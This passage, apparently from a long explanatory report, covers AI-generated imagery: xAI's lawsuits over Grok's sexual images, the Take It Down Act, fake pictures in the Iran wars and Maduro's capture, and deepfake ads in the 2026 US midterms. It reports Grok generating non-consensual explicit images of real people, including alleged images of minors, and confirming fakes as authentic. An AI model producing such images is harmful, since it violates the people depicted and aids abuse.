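SpaceX Super Intelligence holds users responsible. It told reporters that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first suit against a user, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late November it had brought at least three suits against users. Masnick and Bode note on the technology blog Techdirt that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X.

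Musk dismissed the criticism in January as an "excuse for censorship". He also defended Grok's adult setting by saying it allowed only upper-body nudity, in line with American R-rated films, according to TechCentral.ie. That standard limits how explicit a picture may be but does not require the consent of the person in it.

Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports the denial alongside a survivor's allegation that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. The denial does not directly contradict the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, which also counted children in revealing clothes.

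The company is right that a person who requests an illegal image can be guilty of a crime, but a court could also hold the company liable for how it designed and promoted the tool. The company also played a larger role here than in most disputes over what users post, because its software made each picture and its account published it.

### The Take It Down Act and its 48-hour deadline

The main American law on such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-generated image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act gave platforms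 a year to prepare, so the removal duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after the surge on X.

Even if the duty had applied in January, it would have missed many of the pictures. The Act covers nudity, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct, so a woman whom Grok had depicted in an ordinary bikini would generally have no claim under it. It also applies only to publishing images or threatening to publish them, so someone who makes a picture in a private app and keeps it does not break this law. In Britain, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026.

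The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and the Act gives state attorneys general no power to enforce it. This may be one reason Virginia and Oregon relied on consumer law. Another may be that much of the conduct they describe happened before the duty existed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the removal rule while Congress was considering it, expecting platforms to delete too much. A platform that leaves up a reported image risks a penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. A small company with 48 hours to decide will often find it safest to delete without checking. The Act requires a signed request and a statement of good faith, but it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal. A false complaint could therefore take down a news photograph or an adult performer's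 own work.

The incentive is real, but it matters less for intimate images than it would for political speech, because the category is fairly narrow and copies can spread beyond recall during a delay. Ofcom is also cautious about its strongest power, and has said that it would not routinely seek to have a site blocked, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression. It is, however, tightening the rules for platforms. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

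Rules for generators avoid part of the problem, because no existing post disappears when Grok refuses to undress a photograph. Such refusals may also block harmless requests, such as one from a swimwear shop editing a model's picture with her permission. The European Union has taken this approach with a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban will do more than vigorous enforcement of the old rules. The Commission's case against X, still undecided after ten months, gives some weight to that doubt.

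## False pictures and video in breaking news: Iran and Venezuela

People following a war from abroad usually can't recognise a false picture as easily as the women whose photos Grok altered to undress them. A fake clip may show a strike that really happened, and for the first few hours there may be no genuine picture to compare it with. Google had released its video generator Veo 3 less than four weeks before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The fighting lasted twelve days, and a forensics specialist quoted by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, called it the first conflict in which she had seen people use generative AI "at scale".

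### Ruins of Tel Aviv, posted before the war

One 16-second aerial video showed a city of collapsed buildings, with the Arabic caption "Tel Aviv". The Tehran Times, an Iranian outlet, shared it on X as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", and it drew more than 1.9 million views. In *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Steinwehr and Sidibe (2025) used a reverse image search to trace the video to a TikTok account that described itself as "The AI resistance". The account had posted it on 28 May, 16 days before the war began. In one corner two cars merged into one, and the shadows on neighbouring roofs pointed in different directions. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attributed the video to Veo 3. DW published its findings on 18 June, five days into the war.

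The account that made the video was fairly open about using AI, but that information disappeared when other people copied the clip. *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict* (Atkinson, 2025) describes the same thing happening to a video of a missile hitting an apartment block in Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv. Some copies still had the Veo logo in the corner, and others had it cropped out. Both sides spread such material. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Israel's supporters shared synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran, while Iranian state television broadcast AI-generated pictures of Israeli fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down.

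Many viewers asked Grok what was real. One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views, and users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of the early replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, and it also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Its accuracy improved after X users added a correction, called a community note, to the post. Grok began citing the note within about a minute, so much of the improvement came from people who had already checked the video.

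### The Evin prison clip

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. local time. At 12:05 an account on X posted a grainy, six-second black-and-white video that looked like security camera footage of an explosion at the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the New York Times, the BBC and the German channel ARD used or referred to the video in their reports, then deleted it and added disclaimers.

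Fact-checkers at DW found a photograph of the gate from January 2023 with the same missing tiles and bare shrubs as the clip. Pictures taken after the attack showed the plants in full leaf. CBS News reported that experts had also noticed an incorrect sign above the door. Farid publicly questioned the clip the day after it appeared and thought someone had probably used a tool to turn the old photograph into video. Heavy compression made a firm forensic conclusion difficult. By 27 June, fact-checkers at Libération, the Belgian broadcaster VRT and ABC News Australia had also concluded that the clip was not authentic.

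Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced the clip to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Their report for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concludes that an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran the network. They argue that the operators must have known about the strike in advance, because the clip appeared while the bombing was still going on.

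The timing alone is not conclusive, because the clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, long enough for an opportunist with an old photograph and a video generator to make it. The network's second video is better evidence because it would have been harder to improvise. It combined generated images with what seemed to be real footage of guards abusing prisoners, showed signs of professional editing, and appeared within an hour of the last bomb.

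The second video called on people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners. It reached 46,000 views, but the network's other calls to go to the prison drew almost no response from real users. The network therefore had far more success with newsrooms than with the public.

The clip was convincing partly because the attack was real, but it misleadingly suggested a precise strike on the gate. The strikes also damaged a prosecutor's office and two courts, and Iranian authorities said that 80 people had died.

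### A picture of Maduro within twenty minutes

President Trump announced the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro at 4:21 a.m. on 3 January 2026, Task & Purpose reported. Within 20 minutes, a man in Spain who calls himself Ian Weber had posted a picture of Maduro between American soldiers beside an aircraft. He told AFP, in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2026), that he had used Google's Nano Banana Pro with a two-sentence prompt in Spanish: "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo." He cropped out the visible Gemini mark before posting. He had 78 followers and said he wanted to see whether such a small account could make a picture go viral.

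Larger accounts presented the picture as the first photograph of Maduro in custody. One Spanish post reached 2.6 million views, according to *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The Portuguese party Chega, its founder André Ventura and the Polish member of the European Parliament Mariusz Kamiński all shared a picture of the arrest, and several online outlets published it as real. PolitiFact found that a Facebook post by the American activist Benny Johnson had 14,000 shares. Grok told some users who asked about the picture that it was authentic.

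Trump then posted a genuine photograph of Maduro, blindfolded and in a grey tracksuit, aboard an American warship. Rediff's *Trump releases photo of Maduro in custody* (2026) carried it by 12:05 p.m. Washington time, so Weber's picture had been online for less than eight hours when the genuine one appeared.

Fact-checkers exposed the fake the same day, but it kept spreading. On 5 January Weber added a reply saying he had made the picture with AI, but almost nobody engaged with the reply. He left the original post up because he feared fact-checkers would lose track of where the picture came from.

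### Copies with and without a watermark

SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, showed that some copies of the Maduro picture were AI-generated. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) explains that the most widely shared version looked like a photograph of a television screen, which is harder to check. A clearer copy contained the watermark, though only in small areas. In a separate Instagram slideshow of the supposed arrest, detection software found the watermark in large parts of every picture.

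When Full Fact checked near-identical copies, Google's search tool flagged some as made with Google's AI but returned no warning for others, perhaps because people had cropped, filtered or photographed them. Full Fact judged the unflagged copies false because they matched the flagged ones. It also compared them with genuine pictures of Maduro's arrival in the United States, in which the people around him wore black jackets instead of military fatigues. Without the flagged copies, Full Fact could not have used the watermark to tell whether the pictures were AI-made.

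Other fakes could be exposed without checking for a watermark. After claims spread that American forces had bombed the mausoleum of former president Hugo Chávez, the analyst Tal Hagin identified the image shared as evidence as a real photograph from 2013 with the destruction added. The Hugo Chávez Foundation filmed the intact building with a phone showing the date in the shot.

News outlets can still use a false picture after fact-checkers have debunked it. In March 2026, Annie Lab (2026) found Taiwanese outlets using an AI-generated image of Maduro in his cell to illustrate stories about his supposed breakdown in a Brooklyn jail. Colombia Check, a fact-checking organisation, had debunked the image two months earlier. Annie Lab found a SynthID watermark in the copies the outlets used.

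### The 2026 war and an explosion from 2015

By March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and false pictures were far more numerous than in the previous summer. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reports that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in two weeks. They showed huge explosions, ruined streets and protesting soldiers, none of them real. The total counts each item once, however many people copied it.

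Money was one motive for spreading false videos. Euronews (2026) reports that X traced some of the videos to a user in Pakistan who had hacked 31 accounts and renamed them to spread AI-generated footage. It also cites NewsGuard, which counted more than 21.9 million views of images and videos that falsely showed Iran gaining the advantage.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects the work of fact-checkers across Europe, offers a rough comparison between the two wars. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) counted 212 articles about the conflict in June 2025, or 14% of the month's fact-checks. EDMO (2026) counted 665 in March 2026, or 39%. The first war began on 13 June, so the daily rates are:

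June 2025: 212 ÷ 18 days ≈ 12 articles a day

March 2026: 665 ÷ 31 days ≈ 21 articles a day

These totals cover every kind of falsehood about the wars, including old footage with new captions. One such clip shows the chemical explosions that killed 173 people in the Chinese port of Tianjin in August 2015. In 2023 people passed it off as a burning Turkish nuclear plant. In June 2025 people presented it as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv or Haifa, and one post reached 2.1 million views. The clip was back on X on 1 March 2026. PolitiFact used a reverse image search to match it to a BBC video from 2015.

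### How much of it was generated

Fact-checkers disagree about whether generated or recycled material was more common in these wars. EDMO headlined its June 2025 brief with the statement that AI-generated content was leading false news for the first time. Steinwehr and Sidibe, writing five days into the same war, found mainly old videos. In March 2026, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) counted at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight generated images:

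generated share: 8 ÷ (15 + 8) ≈ 35%

That comparison is the most direct, but it is small and comes from one British organisation. Fact-checkers choose widely shared items that they can disprove, so none of these counts gives the share among all false posts.

Both kinds can reach millions of views, as these examples show.

| What the post claimed to show | What it was | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
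| Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, June 2025 | Generated | 6.8 million | DFRLab |
| Israel bombing Iran, June 2025 | Baghdad in 2003 | 2.8 million | Steinwehr and Sidibe |
| Venezuelans weeping with gratitude, January 2026 | Generated | 5.6 million | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien |
| Maduro on a military plane in white pyjamas, January 2026 | Generated | 4.6 million | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien |
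| Crowds supporting Maduro after his capture, January 2026 | A march in November 2025 | 1 million | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien |

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is plausible because people know that fakes exist. In September 2025 a video showed objects falling from an upper window of the White House. Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI. The video was trivial, but a government accused of bombing civilians could make the same denial.

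Ordinary users also reject real footage. Hagin told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people dismissed authentic videos from Venezuela as AI-generated because they did not want them to be true. He said people can also make this mistake innocently, since someone who has seen pictures of Maduro in custody in five different outfits may conclude that every picture is fake, including the real one.

The largest set of experiments on the liar's dividend tested more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. According to the researchers' summary for Brookings, 44% of people who read about a scandal in one experiment said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the false denial. The denial reduced opposition even among people from the opposing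 party. In another experiment, a fact-check cancelled the politician's gain.

When participants watched a video of the scandal, the denial mostly made no difference. Those experiments took place before Veo 3 or Sora 2 existed, when people had better reason to trust video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a different result in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, and conclude that calling genuine footage fake may work for politicians. Greater public awareness of deepfakes could explain the difference, but the two teams also used different material and participants, so the comparison does not show that trust in video has fallen.

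### What view counts leave out

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, and can count the same person more than once. The total includes people who scrolled past, people who laughed at the post, and fact-checkers. It can also include paid views, which Fittarelli and colleagues suspect some posts in the Evin network received. Grok received 353 requests about the airport video, or about one for every 19,000 views. These requests show that some viewers wanted to check the video, but not what the rest believed.

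Sharing an image doesn't prove that someone believed it either. Graphika, a company that studies influence campaigns, argues that people engage with generated content because it supports their point of view. Someone who hated Maduro could enjoy the arrest picture without caring whether it was a real photograph. There is better evidence that the newsrooms that used the Evin clip believed it was real, because they deleted it once they learned of the doubts.

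People could also be fooled by a fake and still be right about the event. Those who believed Weber's picture, for example, were right that American forces had captured Maduro. NewsGuard examined seven fabricated or misrepresented items about the capture, which together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Many of them did not greatly distort the facts, NewsGuard noted, according to The Standard's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture*. The airport video was potentially more harmful, because anyone who believed it would have badly misjudged the damage from Iran's strikes.

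## AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns and outside groups, most of them Republican, used AI to show opponents in scenes that never happened. Many of these ads exaggerated something the opponent really had said or done, which makes it harder to say what was false about them. Viewers rarely knew who made the false war pictures, but American campaign ads name their sponsors, so reporters can ask the sponsors to justify them.

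### Chuck Schumer's real sentence

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, posted an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, in October 2025, during a government shutdown. In the video, he repeats the sentence "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to the news site Punchbowl News about how the shutdown was going for his party, but the committee invented the footage, the voice and the repetition. A small notice in the corner disclosed the use of AI. The committee's spokesperson told critics that the technology was here to stay and that campaigns had to adapt.

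An accurate quotation is a good defence of a printed attack but a weaker defence of this video, because a speaker's tone and expression are part of the meaning. Someone who reads the sentence in an article also reads what Schumer was talking about. The video uses his words, but AI generated the tone and expression that make him seem to gloat while federal workers go unpaid.

### James Talarico, quoted and misquoted

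The same committee used the method again in March 2026 on James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Its ad showed a fabricated video of him reading aloud from his genuine old posts on X, according to Tuquero (2026) in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, a fact-check of several ads about him.

In June, one of six AI ads from a conservative non-profit called Citizens for Sanity showed Talarico in front of a border fence, rolling out a welcome mat for everybody while armed, tattooed men cheered. Talarico had compared the border to a porch that should have a big welcome mat but also "a lock on the door", which the ad left out. In another ad he wore a dress and sang, to the tune of "My Favorite Things", about changing the gender of other people's children. He had said in a 2023 interview that he loved the transgender children who had come to the State Capitol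 to speak up for themselves, but he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

A newspaper advertisement could have shortened the border quotation just as dishonestly without AI. The song is obviously a parody, but viewers could believe its claim about policy even if they don't believe Talarico sang it. The ads appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. Citizens for Sanity did not answer Tuquero's questions. Talarico's spokesperson said that his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not win on the facts.

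The campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, made the best-known of these ads. It shows Talarico scribbling in a Bible with a crayon and announcing, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." In the ad, God then creates six genders. Talarico never gave this speech, which exaggerates remarks he made as a state legislator in 2021, when he called God nonbinary and said that science recognised six biological sexes. The Bible and crayon are not based on those remarks.

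*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that Talarico told NBC he had tried to ban such videos in the Texas legislature "because they are misleading". His objection is easiest to defend for the invented lines. If Paxton's campaign had shown the 2021 footage, Talarico could have complained about the choice of clip but not about a lie. The generated speech gave the campaign a more damaging version of Talarico's views, but it also gave him a fair complaint.

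### Jon Ossoff without a label, Abdul El-Sayed with one

In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of ads showing the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The fund is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The ads mocked the Ossoff campaign's spending on hair and makeup, drawing on real reports but inventing the salon scenes. The narrator says Ossoff "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". Solender found no disclosure of AI in the ads, and Georgia does not require one.

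Ossoff told C-SPAN that the ads were a slippery slope "toward the destruction of truth in political debate" and should come down at once. That is a strong charge against a scene of him having a facial, because few viewers would take it for secret footage and its factual claim, about what the campaign spent, can be checked. His argument works better as a warning about precedent, since the same software could as easily produce a scene of him taking a bribe, released with the same silence.

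The Michigan ad is more troubling, although its sponsor disclosed more. The super PAC Front Line Action showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, in a fabricated family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another generated scene, El-Sayed plays a board game with his half-sister and Piker, using cards with messages such as "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

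Written and spoken notices state that the ad was "created in whole or in part" with AI. The sponsor told CNN that the ad was based on El-Sayed's own statements and on documents about him and people associated with his campaign. Even if that is true of his associates, it does not make the photograph real or the words on the cards his.

Viewers also cannot tell from the notice how much of an ad is generated. "In whole or in part" covers both an ad in which every frame is invented and one with a generated sky behind genuine footage. The board game is plainly staged, but a family photograph is the sort of genuine document an attack ad might include, and viewers cannot determine from the wording whether it is real or generated.

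In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, made the AI disclosure part of her attack on Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor. In her ad, an AI-generated Shapiro says that the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". He then says that he sped up data centre construction after receiving $5 million in political contributions. Viewers learn that Shapiro is not really speaking, but they still hear an allegation of corruption in his voice. Shapiro's spokesperson called the ad cheap and dishonest.

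Other ads had few or no words. A group backed by President Trump's political organisation used several deepfakes of Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for the House in Kentucky. Dembo said he had expected opponents to lie about his record but not about his appearance.

### How Wesleyan counted the ads

No public register lists political ads made with AI. The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), an academic group that tracks political advertising and began publishing figures on AI in May. Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and had their own coders flag suspicious images for the team to confirm. Its spending figures for each ad are estimates from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm.

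The Wesleyan Media Project updated the count on 4 September and published the October total in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The details below come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| | 28 May | 4 September | To 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
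| Ads identified | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Spending on them | $19.7 million | Just under $80 million | $137 million |
| Republican share of ads | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | Not given | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of ads | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Ads without an AI disclaimer | 52% | 69% | 73% |

For the whole 2024 election cycle, the researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

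All these counts are minimums. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a Republican in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but misses subtler uses. For example, AI can generate a handshake that would once have come from stock footage, and viewers would not know it was AI-generated.

The undercount probably affects the other rows too. A disclaimer makes an ad easy to find, so the ads the researchers missed are more likely to be unlabelled. The true share without a disclaimer may well be above 73%. The party shares cover only the AI people noticed. If Democrats used it mostly for backgrounds, which are harder to spot, and Republicans for fake opponents, the count would exaggerate the difference between the parties.

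Part of the increase since May comes from better searching. The project's own coding had just begun then and had not caught up with the ads already on air. But most of the growth is probably real, because 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April.

The dollar figures need a different caution. They measure what sponsors spent on showing the ads, and they include the full cost of an ad in which AI made a single shot. Very little of the $137 million can have gone on generating video, which costs a few dollars a minute. Nor is it a large part of the total. In the two weeks to 11 October alone, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races:

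$137 million ÷ $463 million ≈ 30%

So the known AI ads of the entire cycle cost less than a third of what one fortnight of Senate advertising did.

The September figures also show where the labels were missing. Ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending:

unlabelled: (78% × $80 million) ÷ (69% × 164) ≈ $550,000 per ad

labelled: (22% × $80 million) ÷ (31% × 164) ≈ $350,000 per ad

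A voter was therefore even likelier to meet an unlabelled ad than the 69% suggests, if spending is a fair guide to exposure.

#### The $187 million figure

A higher total of $187 million circulated after the election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short Nieman Lab item, credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero at the journalism institute Poynter and puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That ratio fits Wesleyan's baseline of under $50,000, so the new total may well continue Wesleyan's series.

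Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. That is hard to reconcile with Wesleyan's 81% in October. About 178 of the 220 ads were Republican then, and to raise the share to 90% by adding Republican ads alone would take 200 more:

(178 + 200) ÷ (220 + 200) = 90%

The number of ads would have had to nearly double in just over three weeks, with no new Democratic ads, while spending grew by only 36%. More likely, the 90% is a share of spending, which was already 88% in October, or the two counts classify sponsors differently.

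### Democrats and AI

Candidates of both parties used AI in the Texas primaries to mock opponents and dramatise their attacks (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring. The match is invented, but viewers are unlikely to think it took place, and Gottheimer mainly used AI to make himself look good.

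Democratic sponsors account for about 26 (12%) of the 220 ads in Wesleyan's October count. Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for the AI industry made their voters more tolerant of AI-generated ads. Democratic operatives were also worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). By October, Democrats had turned their reluctance into a strategy. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that they were presenting the ads as typical of a party "that doesn't care about the truth".

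Campaigns in general had been more cautious not long before. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study that found they avoided generative AI for fear of how the press and the public would respond. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the Trump administration's regular use of AI pictures made the practice seem normal.

### State laws and the First Amendment

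Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns around the 2024 election, according to PolitiFact. Solender reports that by October 2026, four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and another 27 required some form of disclosure. Greenwood counts 30 states that require a disclaimer. The small difference may come from laws that forbid deepfakes but exempt labelled ones, since these could be counted as either bans or disclosure rules.

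Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election. For a vote on 3 November that period began on 4 October, so Citizens for Sanity could publish its ads in June without violating the ban. Zelly Martin, who studies political communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already be done by the time the ban applied. A bill requiring disclosure of AI and of substantially altered images passed the Texas House in 2025 but did not become law.

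*AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press report (Goldin, 2026), found that unlabelled AI ads continued despite disclosure laws. Sponsors in the New York governor's race disclosed AI to varying degrees. In one ad against the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign told viewers that it had asked AI for a "truthful" ad about her, then showed a generated scene in which a man outside a police station offers her crack.

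Stricter rules have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A statement does not lose that protection merely because it is false. A state that restricts political speech because of its content normally has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary.

California's law failed that test. It prohibited people from knowingly or recklessly distributing materially deceptive media about candidates and elections in the months around a vote, and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with a cloned voice, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned that the state had less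 restrictive remedies, including existing defamation law and speech in reply. The required label was also a problem because it was so large that it could have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

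In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's criminal ban because it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and a state legislator who had joined his challenge had waited too long to sue. The ruling did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

The California decision is right that a general ban on deceptive media catches too much satire, and the 2026 ads show how hard it is to separate satire from deception. The singing Talarico, for example, is a parody that makes a false claim about policy. A narrower law might cover only realistic scenes that a reasonable viewer would take for a recording. It would probably cover El-Sayed's family photograph but not the Bible and crayon, and it would leave most of the season's AI ads legal.

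### No specific federal rule

No federal law deals specifically with AI in political ads. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule. It said an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies regardless of technology. That ban covers candidates and their agents but not independent super PACs, which ran the Ossoff and El-Sayed ads. The Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2024 that broadcasters announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content, but never adopted the rule.

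Under an older law, broadcasters may not censor candidates' own ads, even if they contain lies, but they may refuse ads from outside groups. A television station could therefore have agreed to Ossoff's demand and dropped the super PAC's ad, but it could not have rejected a qualifying ad from Paxton's campaign for containing invented speech.

Before the election, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they regained control of Congress. A federal rule would at least cover states such as Georgia.

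### How much an ad can persuade

Political ads of any kind usually change few minds. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which some participants saw a real campaign ad and others did not. On average, an ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero with confidence. The effect hardly varied with who sponsored the ad or whether it was an attack ad.

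Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, made the same general point about AI ads to Michigan Public (2026) and said many of them belong to a long tradition of political satire. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that strong direct effects on voters are unlikely, because one more message adds little to the many that voters already see during a campaign. It says effects could be larger where voters have little other information, such as in a local race that no newspaper covers.

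This finding is compatible with a Utah Valley University study that may seem to contradict it. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that participants gave deepfakes credibility scores equal to or higher than those of real videos. If genuine videos rarely persuade people, a deepfake can be just as persuasive and still persuade very few.

The main policy question is whether a generated scene does more harm than the same accusation in another form. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans fabricated scandals about politicians. Up to half of the participants believed the deepfake videos, but the text and audio versions were about as credible. The experiments predate Veo 3 and Sora, so video may have more of an advantage now. If a narrator simply alleging that Ossoff was vain would have done about as much harm, the sponsor gained mainly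 by saving some money with the generated salon scene.

In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Axios, 2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says that people may keep a bad feeling about a politician even from a scene they know is synthetic. This would explain why a sponsor might willingly label an ad. The mechanism is plausible, and an experiment could test it by measuring feelings towards the candidate among viewers who correctly identified the fake. In the same article, the law professor Nathaniel Persily gives more weight to the liar's dividend than to people being deceived.

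### Labels and backlash

Greenwood reports that in a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% also objected to a synthetic version of the candidate's own voice. These answers show what people think campaigns ought to do, but not that a Republican who disapproves of the Bible ad will vote for Talarico.

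There is some experimental evidence of backlash. In 2024 Brennen and colleagues showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with the kinds of AI label that states require. The labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. Similarly, Greenwood's *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* describes a study of consumer advertising in which people were more likely to prefer ads made by humans, though voters may have party loyalties that outweigh such a preference.

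If labels hurt the sponsor, the low rate of disclosure makes sense, because a campaign that voluntarily labels its ads puts itself at a disadvantage to a rival that does not. A compulsory rule would remove that disadvantage, but it would also hurt a candidate who used AI for a harmless background, unless the label had to state what was generated. Labels can only hurt the sponsor if people see them, and Brennen told Michigan Public that people typically do not.

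### Why results cannot settle the question

It is tempting to look at who won. The effect of an ad, however, is a difference between two vote shares:

effect = share with the ad − share the same candidate would have had without it

An election result does not show how the vote would have gone without an AI-generated ad. If the candidate it targets wins by two points, the ad may have had no effect, cut a three-point lead to two, or provoked a backlash that added a point. Comparing races with and without AI ads does not isolate the effect either, because sponsors buy more advertising in close races and the rest of their campaigns also differ. Exit polls that ask voters whether an ad influenced them are little better, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show the ad to randomly chosen voters or areas, and ideally show others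 a conventional ad making the same accusation.

If an ad shifted 0.7% of a million voters who saw it, and the shift lasted until election day, it would move 7,000 votes. That would be enough to decide a very close Senate race, but not most Senate races.

The same mistake is easy to make about elections abroad. Before Indonesia's vote in February 2024, the party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008. In the video, which the party's deputy chairman posted on X, Suharto introduces himself as the country's second president and endorses Golkar's candidates. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards. But viewers knew that Suharto was dead, so the party was relying more on nostalgia than on deception, and the winner had many other advantages.

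Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She condemned it, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won with about 63% of the vote. The video was far more dangerous than any of the American ads described here, because supporters who believed it had a reason not to vote. It did not decide the election, but Connolly's margin does not show how many people it kept from voting.

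## Fraud with generated faces, voices and documents

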